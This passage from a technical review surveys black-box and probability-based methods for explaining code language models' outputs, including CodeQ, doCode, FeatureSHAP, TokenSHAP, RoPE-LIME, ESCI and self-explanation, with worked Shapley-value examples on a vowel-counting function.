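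Khati and colleagues' search compares the probabilities of one token in different contexts, so it can run equally well when that token is a bug. The search therefore doesn't depend on confidence tracking correctness, and they do not say that they assume it does.

They prefer this search to KernelSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, partly to save computation, but it does so only when rationales are short. They estimate that KernelSHAP needs about 3,048 model evaluations to explain one prediction from 500 tokens of context. Their own method would need 3,479 to find a seven-token rationale in the same context, and their example rationale for an `else` has at least seven tokens.

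### What CodeQ found

For code completion, the researchers used CodeParrot-small, which has 110 million parameters. They gave it 400 Python prompts that mixed code and description in different ways, and sampled 30 outputs for each prompt. They sorted the rationale tokens into programming and language categories and combined the results. For Java test generation, they used a 400-million-parameter version of BART, an older model that reads the whole input before generating text.

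They report that grouping tokens into categories reduced the entropy of the rationales, a measure of how unpredictable they are, by 46% to 52%. They conclude that the categories capture real structure in the model's reasoning. However, merging items into groups can never increase entropy, and arbitrary categories would also have reduced it. The test would need to show that the chosen categories do better.

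The study's main finding is that CodeParrot-small relies more on shallow syntax than on program logic. Structural tokens such as indentation appeared in rationales about 1.19 million times, compared with about 1,700 times for loops. However, these are raw counts, and Python code contains far more indentation than loops. On one set of prompts, the median probability in rationales was 0.092 for loop tokens and 0.187 for exceptions, compared with 0.064 for structural tokens. This suggests the model may have made good use of loops and exceptions when they were present.

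The results for Java tests are easier to interpret. The generated tests depended mostly on the code they tested, as they should. The method under test had an average influence of 0.5, compared with 0.22 for its signature and 0.14 for the surrounding class.

A study with 37 researchers and students compared CodeQ's rationales with human judgement. Participants examined ten outputs, eight of them wrong, and picked the input tokens they thought were responsible for part of each output. Khati and colleagues compared these selections with CodeQ's using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens in both selections by the number in either. The similarity was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation. Even so, 84% of participants agreed that the method was useful for interpreting a model's output, and 56% that it was useful for debugging a model.

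Khati and colleagues interpret the low overlap as a gap between human and model reasoning. That is reasonable for such a small model, but the overlap could also be low because CodeQ picked the wrong tokens. Participants were guessing at what influenced the model, so their choices can help assess whether a rationale is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not compare CodeQ with another explanation method.

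### doCode: what changes a model's performance

Another method from the group, doCode, is designed to explain why a model performs better on some code than on other code. *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that seems to do worse when its input contains bugs. The bugs might be responsible, or buggy code might tend to be longer and harder to predict.

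doCode starts with a diagram of what the researcher believes causes what. From this it derives a formula for the effect of interest, estimates the effect from data, and then tries to break the estimate, for example by replacing the supposed cause with random values. If *t* is the condition of interest (buggy or fixed code), *y* the model's performance and *z* a confounder such as length, the formula is

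$$p(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_z p(y \mid t, z)\, p(z)$$

The method compares buggy and fixed code of the same length and averages the results over all lengths. In the group's experiment, bugs and performance appeared strongly associated, but the estimated causal effect was about −0.0002, practically zero. The number of layers in a model also correlated with its token probabilities, but the estimated effect was again close to zero. Near-duplicate code in the training data did appear to affect performance.

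doCode mostly measures performance by cross-entropy loss or the probability of the next token in existing code, which a chat interface would not usually provide. But it can also use measures of text similarity, and that version could run with text-only access as long as the researcher changes the input rather than the model. In describing the method, Palacio and colleagues treat the probabilities as a measure of how well the model predicts code and do not say that they assume calibration. An analysis of what raises or lowers those probabilities does not need that assumption, but a claim about which code is more likely to contain bugs would need it.

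### What later work has changed

The scores from ASTrust and doCode are now mainly of historical interest. They describe small models that began writing code immediately, while many current models reason first, often in tokens the user cannot see. Knowing that exceptions were easier for a 2022 model to predict than variable names is little help in working out where a current model is likely to go wrong.

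Later research also casts doubt on averaging. *Code Is More Than Text* scores code by its least confident tokens, which would have caught the bug in the vowel function that the median missed. Even this method may fail on harder tasks, since low confidence did not reliably mark the incorrect programs on BigCodeBench.

CodeQ, the newest of the William & Mary methods, requires more access than ASTrust. Khati and colleagues expect it to apply more widely as developers release larger models with accessible weights, but those releases would not help anyone explain a closed model.

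The syntax tree is the easiest part of this approach to transfer to closed-source models. Parsing requires only the code's text, and the tree can organise any scores attached to pieces of code, not just probabilities. For example, an explainer with text-only access can use the tree to decide which statements to remove from a function that the model is asked to summarise.

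## The case for changing the prompt and comparing outputs

If a developer deletes a requirement from a prompt and the model then writes different code, the requirement mattered. This comparison requires no probabilities, so it works with text-only access. Vitale and colleagues built FeatureSHAP on this argument and describe it as the first fully automated black-box explanation method for software engineering. It avoids the dependence on calibration that they criticise in ASTrust, CodeQ and doCode.

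The approach also lets someone other than the provider explain the model's outputs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that a company could conceal a model's undesirable behaviour by choosing which altered prompts to test. An outsider who can query the model can choose the prompts instead.

Comparing outputs can show that a requirement had an effect, but not how the model used it. If the model's code varies from run to run, the difference may be due to chance. An unchanged output also does not prove that a requirement was irrelevant. Suppose a prompt contains both "Ignore case" and "Treat capitals as lower case". Deleting either sentence changes nothing, because the other still applies, but deleting both may bring back the capital-letter bug. Most of the methods below therefore delete features in combination as well as one at a time.

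### LIME, SHAP and the Shapley value

Most of the ideas come from two older methods, LIME and SHAP. Researchers developed them to explain models that return a number, such as the probability that an email is spam.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many copies of an input with random features missing and records the model's response to each. It then fits a simple, usually linear model that predicts the response from which features are present. A feature's weight in the simple model is its attribution. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) explains that LIME can also apply a penalty that pushes the weights of minor features to zero. This makes the explanation shorter but less exact.

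SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The features are the team, and the value function gives the earnings of every possible smaller team. If *N* is the set of all *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

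The bracket is the change in the value function when feature *i* joins the subset *S*. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

For a worked example, suppose the model gets the vowel function right this time and writes `return sorted(c for c in s.lower() if c in "aeiou")`. The prompt has three features: the task (A), "Ignore case" (B) and "Return a sorted list" (C). The explainer runs the model on all eight subsets, and a comparator measures how similar each output is to the original code. These similarities are invented:

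| Features left in the prompt | Similarity to the original code |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.7 |
| B and C | 0.2 |
| A, B and C | 1 |

With three features, the weight is 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 when it has one member and 1/3 when it has two. The Shapley value of the task is therefore

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.6-0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.8-0.1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.7-0.1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-0.2) \approx 0.683$$

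The same calculation gives 0.183 for the case rule and 0.133 for the sorting rule.

The three scores add up to 1, the difference between the full prompt's similarity and the empty prompt's. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) call this property efficiency in *llmSHAP*. The Shapley value also gives equal scores to features that always contribute equally, and zero to a feature that never changes anything. A language model can return text even for an empty prompt, so Naudot and colleagues measure the total relative to that output's value instead of assuming the value is zero.

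The leave-one-out scores, which use only the last four rows of the table, are 0.8 for the task, 0.3 for the case rule and 0.2 for the sorting rule, for a total of 1.3. Naudot and colleagues give a more extreme example in which two features have no effect alone and an effect of 1 together. Removing either one loses the whole effect, so each scores 1, for a total of 2. Repeated requirements have the opposite problem. If either of two sentences is enough to produce the whole effect, both score zero. The Shapley value gives each feature 0.5 in both cases.

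Whether the Shapley value is the better measure depends on the purpose. A developer thinking of deleting "Ignore case" from this prompt wants to know the effect of deleting it, which is the drop of 0.3. The Shapley value of 0.183 also reflects prompts that no developer would send, such as "Ignore case" with no task. It is more useful for dividing credit among all the parts of a prompt, especially when some overlap.

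### TokenSHAP: Shapley-style scores from text

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, adapted the idea to language models that return only text. Their method treats each token or word in the prompt as a feature and works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and keep the response.
2. Run it on every version of the prompt with exactly one token missing, and on a random sample of other subsets.
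3. Measure how similar each new response is to the original one.
4. Score each token by taking the average similarity for prompts that include it and subtracting the average for prompts that don't.

TokenSHAP measures similarity with TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word appears and gives less weight to words that are common across the texts. This is a crude way to compare programs. Renaming a program's variables would make it look different even though it behaves identically, and reordering its words would not change the counts even if it changed what the program does.

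The average in step 4 also differs from the Shapley formula, because it counts every subset equally instead of weighting subsets by size. With all eight subsets from the vowel example, it gives 0.675, 0.175 and 0.125. A basic version of LIME, a linear regression that counts all eight subsets equally, gives the same three numbers. They are close to the Shapley values here, but they add up to 0.975 instead of 1.

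Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether it scored them lower than the original words. It did, by 0.033 on average. But a baseline that assigned scores at random also produced a gap, of 0.017, although its expected gap is zero, so the test seems to have been noisy. An inserted word can also change a model's response, and a low score for that word would then be a mistake.

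### How FeatureSHAP works

FeatureSHAP applies the same approach to larger pieces of the input. Vitale and colleagues described it in a December 2025 preprint, and a revised version appeared in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in 2026. It has three replaceable components: a splitter that divides the input into features, a modifier that alters them and a comparator that measures how much the output changed.

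FeatureSHAP splits the input into features that must cover all of it without overlapping or changing its text. For prose, such as a description of a function to write, it uses GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to do the splitting. The instructions include three manually divided prompts as examples and require every feature to be an exact excerpt. FeatureSHAP also checks that joining the excerpts reproduces the original text.

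One example prompt describes a function that searches JSON files for a string. The prompt has nine features, one of which is "Note that:". Another is "not just as a substring in the file content", which makes little sense without the clause before it. Even pieces this small are separate features, so FeatureSHAP may test prompts that include them without their context.

For source code, the splitter uses the Tree-sitter parser. It makes one feature out of the function's declaration and one out of each top-level statement. Suppose a developer asks for a summary of this longer version of the vowel function:

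```python
def vowels(s):
    result = []
    for c in s.lower():
        if c in "aeiou":
            result.append(c)
    return sorted(result)
```

The four features are the `def` line, the line that creates `result`, the whole `for` loop and the `return` line. The `if` inside the loop has no score of its own. A function whose body is one long loop would have only two features, so the explanation would be of little use.

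FeatureSHAP's modifier deletes the chosen features and leaves the rest unchanged. Deletion is simple and matches the Shapley value's idea of a feature being present or absent, but it can produce strange inputs. For example, without the line `result = []`, the function above uses an undefined variable. If the model's new summary mentions this, the comparator will register a change that reflects the broken code more than the line's role in the original summary. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that deletion can produce unusual inputs and regard this as inherent in perturbation methods.

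FeatureSHAP compares generated programs using CodeBLEU, which combines the overlap between their token sequences with similarities in their syntax trees and in how data moves between their variables. For summaries, it uses BERTScore, which compares words using a language model's representations of them in context, so a paraphrase can score highly. Both metrics return a continuous score.

Vitale and colleagues considered two simpler comparators and rejected both. One was whether the code passes its tests. If the original code and the new code both fail, this comparison shows no change, however different they are. The buggy vowel function would fail a test on "Apple" with or without the sorting rule, so the rule would seem to have no influence. The other was exact match, which would treat two correct implementations, or two summaries that mean the same thing, as completely different if their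 wording differed at all.

These are good reasons if the aim is to explain why the model wrote this particular text. But if a developer wants to know which requirements the model needs to write working code, test results are the right thing to measure.

CodeBLEU also measures how much the code changed, which can differ from how much the change matters. Removing `.lower()` edits one short expression but breaks the function for capital letters. Replacing the whole expression with an equivalent loop changes far more of the text without affecting behaviour. "Ignore case" could therefore get a low score because it changes little text, even though it has a large effect on what the program does. One remedy would be a comparator that runs both programs on the same inputs and counts how often their results agree. Unlike pass/fail, it could detect a difference between two programs that both fail their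 tests.

FeatureSHAP reports its scores as shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so they cannot show that a feature made the original output less likely. A sentence that contradicts the other requirements might have this effect, and its Shapley value can then be negative.

### How many times the model has to run

An exact Shapley value requires an output for every subset of the features, or 2ⁿ runs for *n* features. In an example from Vitale and colleagues, a splitter groups a 200-token input into 8 features, which reduces the number of subsets from 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) to 256. That is still a lot of runs for one explanation, because each run generates a whole new program or summary.

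Each subset appears in the calculation for all eight features, so software that reran the model every time would make 2,048 calls instead of 256. Naudot and colleagues avoid this by storing each subset's output and reusing it. They also show that storage matters when the model's outputs are random. Without it, two runs on the same subset can give different values that no longer cancel in the sum, so the scores may not add up to the right total. Reusing stored outputs ensures that the scores always add up, but they still depend on the one output the model happened to generate for each subset, so they can change when somebody repeats the whole analysis.

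Naudot and colleagues also propose a method that needs less computation because it scores neighbouring features together. It slides a window along the prompt and tries every combination of the features inside the window, leaving the rest of the prompt in place. The results match the leave-one-out scores when the window holds one feature and the Shapley values when it covers the whole prompt. The method misses overlap between distant parts of a prompt. If the first and last sentences state the same requirement, a short window never removes both at once, so each gets a score of zero.

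Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduce the number of runs in a different way. By default, LIME uses thousands of altered inputs, however many features there are. Their variant, C-LIME, uses 5 or 10 per feature and removes only a few features at a time, which keeps the altered prompts close to the original.

| Method | Runs for 8 features | Runs for 200 features |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 9 | 201 |
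| Sliding window of three features, with stored outputs | 28 | 796 |
| C-LIME with ten altered prompts per feature | About 80 | About 2,000 |
| Exact Shapley value | 256 | About 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

MExGen, the framework that includes C-LIME, also saves runs by scoring large features first and subdividing only the most important ones. Suppose a prompt has ten sentences of twenty words each. Leave-one-out scores for every word would take 201 runs. Scoring the sentences first takes 11 runs, and scoring each word of the top sentence takes another 20, for 31 in total. However, this method could miss an important word in a sentence that scored poorly. This could easily happen when two sentences repeat a requirement, since each would have a leave-one-out score of zero and the method would subdivide neither.

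TokenSHAP and FeatureSHAP limit computation by running only a set share of all subsets, called the sampling ratio. In Horovicz and Goldshmidt's tests, a ratio of 0.2 could add noise without making the scores much more accurate, and clear improvements began at about 0.4. A ratio of 0.4 means running 102 subsets for 8 features but more than 419,000 for 20, because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature.

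### What a sampling ratio of 0 computes

Vitale and colleagues set the sampling ratio to 0 in their experiments to save money and time. Horovicz and Goldshmidt explain that at this setting TokenSHAP, from which FeatureSHAP takes its sampling, still runs every version of the prompt that omits exactly one feature. Eight features therefore require nine runs, including the original.

These are the same runs that the leave-one-out method needs, but TokenSHAP combines them differently. In the vowel example, the prompts that include the task have similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, for an average of 0.75, and the one without it has a similarity of 0.2. The task's score is the difference, 0.55. The table compares this with the other calculations:

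| Calculation | Task | Case rule | Sorting rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.683 | 0.183 | 0.133 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| TokenSHAP's averages, all subsets | 0.675 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.975 |
| TokenSHAP's averages, ratio 0 | 0.55 | −0.20 | −0.35 | 0 |

The two rules have negative scores in the last row because the average for prompts that include the case rule also covers the prompt without the task, which has a very low similarity. The negative scores do not mean that the rules pushed the model away from the original code. With a ratio of 0, the scores always add up to zero and rank the features in the same order as the leave-one-out scores.

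TokenSHAP then normalises the scores so that users can compare them across prompts, but Horovicz and Goldshmidt do not specify the formula. Dividing by the total is impossible when the total is zero. One option would be to raise all the scores equally until the lowest is zero, then divide by the new total. This would give the task 86%, the case rule 14% and the sorting rule 0%, even though deleting the sorting rule changed the code. Percentages like these show which features mattered more, but are a poor guide to how much each one mattered.

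It is also unclear whether FeatureSHAP's published scores all come from this shortcut. Vitale and colleagues write that they left out inputs with more than 12 features in their tests with irrelevant sentences because exact Shapley values require every subset. Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, so the limit makes sense for an exact calculation. But at a ratio of 0, twelve features require only 13 runs, so there would be little reason for a limit. A FeatureSHAP score may therefore not be a true Shapley value, and if it was computed at a ratio of 0, it has the same weakness as other leave-one-out scores when requirements overlap.

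### Other things to measure and other ways to change a prompt

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the term "scalarizer" for any function that turns a model's output into a number. Comparators are scalarizers that measure similarity to the original output. MExGen offers several comparators that need only the model's text output. They suit summaries and answers to questions better than code. One gives the new output to a separate, accessible language model and computes the probability that this model would generate the original output from it. This produces a probability-based score, but the probabilities come from the separate model, not the one being explained. Another comparator estimates whether the new output follows logically from the original. A later section compares how well they work.

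A scalarizer can also ignore the original output. One that Naudot and colleagues mention scores how positive or negative a response is. For code, an explainer could record whether the program imports an outside library. The attributions would show which parts of the prompt made the model more likely to import one. A comparator could not isolate this, because it combines every difference between two programs into a single number.

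Lauziere and colleagues measure how well the model performs a task and use regression to work out which parts of the prompt help. They divide a prompt into slots, each of which can be empty or contain one of several texts. In their demonstration, the question was "3+2=". One slot held one of seven instructions or nothing, and each of ten others held a worked sum or nothing. Five of the sums were correct and five were wrong. They ran all 8,192 possible prompts on two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

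The score for each prompt was based on the probability of the answer "5". The separate effects of the instructions and sums explained 72% of the variation in the score for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Wrong sums made both models worse, but correct ones did not always help, and the instructions had inconsistent effects. The results cover a single arithmetic question, so they provide little evidence about programming. But the method does not require probabilities. Lauziere and colleagues suggest that users of closed models could score an answer by whether it is correct or includes certain text, or have another language model grade it.

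Regression can also include interactions, which are effects that appear only when two or more parts of the prompt are present together. For the similarities in the vowel example, it gives 0.6 for the task alone and 0.1 for each rule alone. The task and the case rule together add another 0.1, and all three parts together add a further 0.1. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the parts involved, so the case rule gets 0.1 for its own effect, half of the first interaction and a third of the second, for a total of 0.183. The regression keeps these effects separate, which shows that much of the case rule's influence depends on the task being present.

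The features can also come from outside the user's request, such as from retrieved documentation. *Towards Explainability for Language Models in Security Testing*, a University of Waterloo thesis, examines models that use such documentation to generate test cases for communication protocols. Testers may use these cases as starting points for fuzz testing, which runs a program on many altered inputs to find faults, so poor cases can reduce how much of the program the testing covers. The thesis adapts existing explanation methods to analyse which documentation the models relied on, using only black-box access.

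The thesis uses the official specification of FTP, an old file transfer protocol, and two synthetic protocols. FTP may be in a model's training data, so removing a passage about it might not change the output, even if the model would need such a passage for an unfamiliar protocol. The synthetic protocols are newly invented, so the model has to rely on their documentation. The thesis reports that the explanations differed statistically from those for random data and were plausible, though some were unexpected and the method needs further tuning.

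Besides deleting tokens, one can replace them. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) replaces a token with others that have similar meanings. Because a model's outputs vary by chance, the method generates several outputs from the original prompt and several from each altered one. It measures how much the original outputs differ from each other and how much they differ from the new ones. If the two amounts are about the same, there is no sign that the replacement had an effect. The method estimates the size of the effect and gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the replacement had no effect.

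Sampling several outputs per prompt guards against mistaking random variation for a token's influence, but it requires many runs. With three replacements for each token and ten outputs per prompt, a 30-token prompt would need 910 runs, including ten for the original prompt.

Rauba and colleagues also measure something different from the deletion methods. If they replaced "sorted" with "ordered" in the vowel prompt, the model would probably write the same code and the word would get a low score, even though deleting the whole requirement might leave the list unsorted. The low score would mean that the exact wording made little difference. That is useful to someone revising a prompt, but it does not show whether the model followed the requirement.

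## The case for using another model or the model's own account

Explaining one output by perturbing the prompt can take hundreds of runs of the closed model. A developer can avoid most of these runs by testing the perturbed prompts on an open surrogate model. The developer can also ask the closed model which parts of the prompt mattered, which takes even less computation.

### RoPE-LIME: scoring a fixed output on an open model

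Picov and Goru developed RoPE-LIME from gSMILE, an earlier adaptation of LIME in which the closed model writes a new answer to every changed prompt. They point out that this is expensive, and that a small change to a prompt can lead to a very different answer, which makes the scores noisy. RoPE-LIME needs only one answer from the closed model:

1. Send the prompt to the closed model and keep its output.
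2. Divide the prompt into features, such as words or sentences, and make copies of it with different features missing.
3. Give each copy to the surrogate together with the kept output, and compute the probability of every token in that output.
4. Measure how far these probabilities are from the ones the surrogate gives with the full prompt.
5. Give more weight to the copies that are most similar to the original prompt.
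6. Fit a linear regression to the changes from step 4, as LIME does.

Step 3 is the fixed-target scoring that chat interfaces prevent on the closed model itself. If *z_j* lists the features in copy *j*, *d_j* is the change from step 4 and *w_j* is the weight from step 5, the regression coefficients *β* and the final scores *a* are

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_j w_j\,(d_j - z_j \cdot \beta)^2, \qquad a_i = \frac{|\hat\beta_i|}{\sum_k |\hat\beta_k|}$$

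Suppose the closed model wrote the correct vowel function, with `s.lower()`. The surrogate might give `.lower` a probability of 60% with the full prompt and 10% without the requirement "Ignore case" (invented numbers). The requirement would then get a high score. It would also score high if deleting it made `.lower` much more likely, because the formula discards the sign of each coefficient.

"RoPE" stands for rotary positional embeddings, which many language models use to represent how far apart tokens are. RoPE-LIME uses them in step 5 to measure how similar two prompts are. Deleting a sentence shifts the position of every later word but leaves most distances between neighbouring words unchanged, so this measure is less sensitive to the shift.

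Picov and Goru used GPT-4o mini as the closed model and Qwen-8B as the surrogate. They compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE on 50 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and did not test code. They labelled the five most influential words in each question by hand and used 60 changed prompts per question. RoPE-LIME's F1 score, which measures how well a method finds the labelled words without picking others, was 0.51, compared with 0.37 for gSMILE. On AUROC, the chance that a labelled word outscores an unlabelled one, RoPE-LIME got 0.56 and gSMILE 0.43, where random scores would get 0.5. RoPE-LIME's scores are still poor, as the researchers acknowledge, but it needed only one closed-model call per question instead of about 60.

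They also tested how to choose the changed prompts on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The features were sentences, and the right answers were the sentences human annotators had marked as supporting facts.

| Sentences in the input | Questions | F1, RoPE-LIME's sampling | F1, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
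| 6–8 | 99 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 9–11 | 99 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

These results somewhat overstate how well the sampling method performs. Picov and Goru tried several settings and report the best for each row, and in the last row the runner-up scored only 0.48. The method also used more runs than leave-one-out on long inputs. With natural logarithms, their formula gives about 35 changed prompts for 13 sentences, compared with 13 for leave-one-out.

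In both tests, the labels record what people thought was relevant, so agreement with them is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### ESCI: a surrogate trained on the closed model's outputs

An off-the-shelf surrogate knows nothing about the closed model beyond the one output it scores. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, instead train a surrogate on thousands of the closed model's answers. Their method, ESCI, requires only text:

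1. Collect 20,000 prompts and the closed model's responses to them.
2. Convert each sentence into a vector with an existing sentence encoder.
3. Train an energy-based model, a network that gives every pair of prompt and response a single number called its energy. Training lowers the energy of real pairs and raises that of false ones.
4. Train a second network, the interpreter, to pick the prompt sentences that best account for a chosen output sentence.
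5. Periodically send the closed model only the sentences the interpreter picked, and update the energy-based model with the new responses. This step is optional.

The false pairs in step 3 determine what the energy measures. Some pair a prompt with an answer from a person or another language model, so the network learns the closed model's style. Others pair part of a prompt with part of the response to a different prompt, so the network learns which content belongs together. Rezaee and colleagues give the second kind of training 90% of the weight because networks trained on style alone reacted more to phrases such as "Okay!" than to the user's question.

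For an output sentence *y_T*, the interpreter learns to minimise

$$E(x_{\text{picked}}, y_T) - E(x_{\text{rest}}, y_T) + \lambda\,\lVert m \rVert_1$$

where *E* is the energy and *m* contains a number between 0 and 1 for each prompt sentence. The picked sentences should fit the output well, the rest should fit it badly, and the last term penalises picking too many.

The networks have 181 million parameters in total and took about 30 hours to train on two modest graphics processors. Once trained, they produce explanations without calling the closed model. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that the 20,000 training calls are offset after 20 prompts, compared with a version of LIME that makes 1,000 calls per prompt. Leave-one-out needs only 16 calls for a 15-sentence prompt, so ESCI would need 1,250 such prompts to offset its training calls. The researchers also describe the trained networks as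 specific to one task, and a new version of the closed model might require new training data.

They tested ESCI on question answering and on writing biographies from lists of facts, again without any code. To measure faithfulness, they ran the target model on only the selected sentences, then on only the remaining ones. Another model judged how strongly each new text supported the original output sentence. The table shows the difference between the two results for the biographies, and a higher difference is better.

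| Source of the attribution | Explaining Llama-3.1-8B | Explaining Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, using only text | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked for its opinion | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Llama, asked for its opinion | 0.066 | 0.143 |
| Gemma, asked for its opinion | 0.083 | 0.289 |
| Matching words between prompt and output | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

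ESCI does nearly as well as LIME here at a fraction of the cost per explanation. But with cosine similarity between sentences instead, ESCI scored 0.023 for both models, while simple word matching scored 0.240 and 0.247. Word matching doesn't query the target model, so it is hard to tell how much ESCI learned about that model beyond which sentences share a subject.

The researchers treated Llama and Gemma, which are open models, as closed. For GPT-4o mini, the only closed target, they measured how often ESCI's top choice was among the prompt sentences that language models rated highest. It was 64% to 75% of the time, and least often when GPT-4o mini itself did the rating.

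### When the surrogate and the closed model disagree

The main objection to surrogates is that their scores describe the wrong model. Suppose the closed model uses `s.lower()` in every vowel function by default, while the surrogate uses it only when the prompt includes "Ignore case". RoPE-LIME would give that phrase a high score, but deleting it would not change the closed model's code.

A surrogate's confidence errors also affect the scores. If a program uses a library that is newer than the surrogate's training data, the surrogate may assign very low probability to ordinary calls to that library. A prompt sentence that names the library could then get an inflated score because it raises the surrogate's probability for those calls, even though the closed model did not need the sentence to produce them. Better calibration in the closed model would not fix this, since RoPE-LIME never uses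 that model's probabilities.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested the objection directly. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. For each model they computed the log-odds of "yes" and how much this number changed when they deleted feature *i*:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{yes} \mid x) - \log P(\text{no} \mid x), \qquad \Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{-i})$$

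They then calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that another model's numbers explain.

| Median r² on BoolQ | Log-odds of the answer | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of models, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| An open and a closed model, deleting sentences | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| All pairs of models, deleting words | 0.719 | 0.168 |

Two models can therefore give similar answers for different reasons, and the problem is worse for small features. Random variation explains little of the disagreement over sentences, because repeated measurements agreed with an r² of at least 0.913. However, the contrast between the two columns is partly an artefact, because models that answer correctly will agree on the answers even if their confidence differs. Among questions with the same correct answer, most of the gap disappears, but only because agreement on the log-odds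 falls, while agreement on attributions stays at about 0.43.

An average of 0.4 can include some very good explanations. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o and checked whether Qwen found the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o's answer. In the third of prompts where one segment most strongly supported the answer, Qwen found it 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple word-overlap method and 29% for chance. In the other prompts, Qwen's rate was 47%. In all twelve pairs of models they tried, the surrogate's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where its explanation was reliable.

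This is the best available evidence on surrogate mismatch, but it covers only tasks with a few possible answers. A program has many tokens, and models might agree more on some, such as a closing bracket, than on others. The researchers also had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because, they say, those models expose no log-probabilities. A developer using such a model can still test a surrogate by deleting requirements from a few typical prompts, seeing which deletions change the closed model's programs most, and checking whether the surrogate ranks those requirements highest.

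Picov and Goru answer the objection only indirectly. They argue from their MMLU results that good attributions for short prompts do not strictly require the closed model. The results cannot settle this, because the test compared the attributions with human labels.

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, offer a stronger reply for a different purpose. They trace the actions of agents, which are models that act through tools, to their sources in the visible history. If a customer-service agent cancels a booking, an auditor may want to know which policy allowed it or where the booking number came from. Their method combines gradients from three small open models (2 to 3 billion parameters each) with each passage's relevance to the auditor's question. On actions by GPT-4.1, it found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared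 with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole history.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on open models, surrogates that behaved more like the agent's model did not consistently give better attributions, and some gave better attributions than the agent's own model. They conclude that a surrogate need not reproduce the agent's actions. That holds for their task, where the right answer is a source that annotators can find in the history. It does not apply to what influenced the closed model, a question they explicitly set aside. For a coding agent, their approach might trace a function name to the file that contains it, even if the model would have guessed the name without that file.

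### Asking the model itself

A model's own account appears to avoid the mismatch because the model being explained supplies the explanation. It also works with text-only access and costs almost nothing.

An early test of a model's own account was promising. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT classify 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and score the importance of every word. They compared these scores with leave-one-out scores and LIME on five measures of faithfulness, and no method was clearly best. ChatGPT gave its scores along with its classification, while LIME took an average of 183 queries and about 20 minutes per sentence.

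However, the three methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered, so their similar results may mean the tests could not separate good explanations from bad ones. The tests relied on the confidence ChatGPT stated in its answer, usually a round number. When ChatGPT explained before answering, deleting a single word left this number unchanged 82.6% of the time.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for self-explanation. It tests whether other models predict a model's behaviour more accurately when they can read its explanations. The explanations improved prediction accuracy for every model studied, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Larger proprietary models were not clearly better at explaining themselves than smaller ones. These gains show that the explanations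 contain information about behaviour, but an individual explanation can still be wrong about a particular requirement.

Rezaee and colleagues' results are mixed. They write that ESCI is more faithful than the models' own accounts, and their table supports this for Llama. But Gemma's account of its own output scored 0.289, higher than any other method in the table above. Measured by cosine similarity, both models' own accounts scored below zero, meaning the sentences the models picked preserved less of the output than the ones they left out.

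These studies of self-explanation mostly concern film reviews, biographies and similar text, so their numbers may not apply to programs. (Vitale and colleagues did compare FeatureSHAP with GPT-5-mini as an attributor, which a later section covers.)

### Why a plausible account can be wrong

A model writes an explanation the same way it writes code, by generating likely tokens. It can match "Ignore case" to `s.lower()` using only the prompt and the program, and a programmer who had never used the model could write the same explanation. The model doesn't have to work out what it would have written if the prompt hadn't said "Ignore case".

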